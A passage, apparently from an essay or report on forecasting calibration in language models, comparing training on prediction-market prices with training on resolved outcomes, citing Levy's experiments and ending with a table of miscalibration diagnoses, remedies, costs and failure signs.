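Market prices are a less noisy training target than event outcomes. Levy tested the effect of this noise by training a small model on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the true answer. In another, a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of counting as 100 and otherwise counted as 0, just as a real event either happens or doesn't. After 512 problems, the model got about 75% right in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for correct formatting got about 67%,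 so training on random outcomes worked no better than rewarding formatting alone.

Levy then trained models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 most heavily traded markets. The smallest model's average log penalty, measured against those prices, fell from 1.66 to 0.42, below the 0.62 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. But learning the market's bias would also lower the penalty, so the result can't show whether the forecasts were right.

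Levy's models that trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. They can't be compared fairly with the price-trained models, because the questions and sources of information differed. In a note from October 2026, Levy adds that the outcome training used GRPO with the harmful division, which weakens its results. But that division usually pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it doesn't obviously explain the 50% answers. Ye and colleagues' success suggests that training on outcomes can work with a larger model and a better algorithm.

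Whether to train on market prices or on outcomes depends on how many similar events are available. Suppose events with a 2% chance trade at 5 cents. Each price is off by three percentage points, while a single outcome, which is 0 or 1, is typically off by 14. Averaging outcomes reduces their error, which falls to three points after about 22 independent events. Beyond that, outcomes are the better guide, because averaging doesn't remove the bias in the prices. Developers with few outcomes could first correct the prices, using a slope fitted to past results, and keep as many outcomes as they can for testing.

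| Diagnosis | Remedy | Cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model hedges a sound estimate | Ask for the safety margin separately; announce a log score | A few trial prompts | It still overstates a stated 1% chance |
| The answer format hides small chances | Allow decimals or ask for "1 in N" | Almost nothing | Events with very different chances still get the same number |
| The model neglects base rates | Supply one | Finding a suitable comparison group | Forecasts stay at the base rate despite strong evidence |
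| The model combines evidence badly | Use LEAP | About twice the tokens | Events at 1–5% happen more or less often than stated |
| Training rewarded only correct answers | Use RLCR, or DCPO with a squared error | Retraining, with access to the model's weights | Confidence piles up at 0% and 100%, or accuracy falls |
| The model misjudges outside events | Train on outcomes, without GRPO's division | Thousands of resolved questions, free of leaks | Forecasts collapse to 50% or to the ends of the scale |
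| Outcomes are too scarce for training | Train on corrected prices | Any bias that the correction missed | Forecasts match prices better but outcomes no better |
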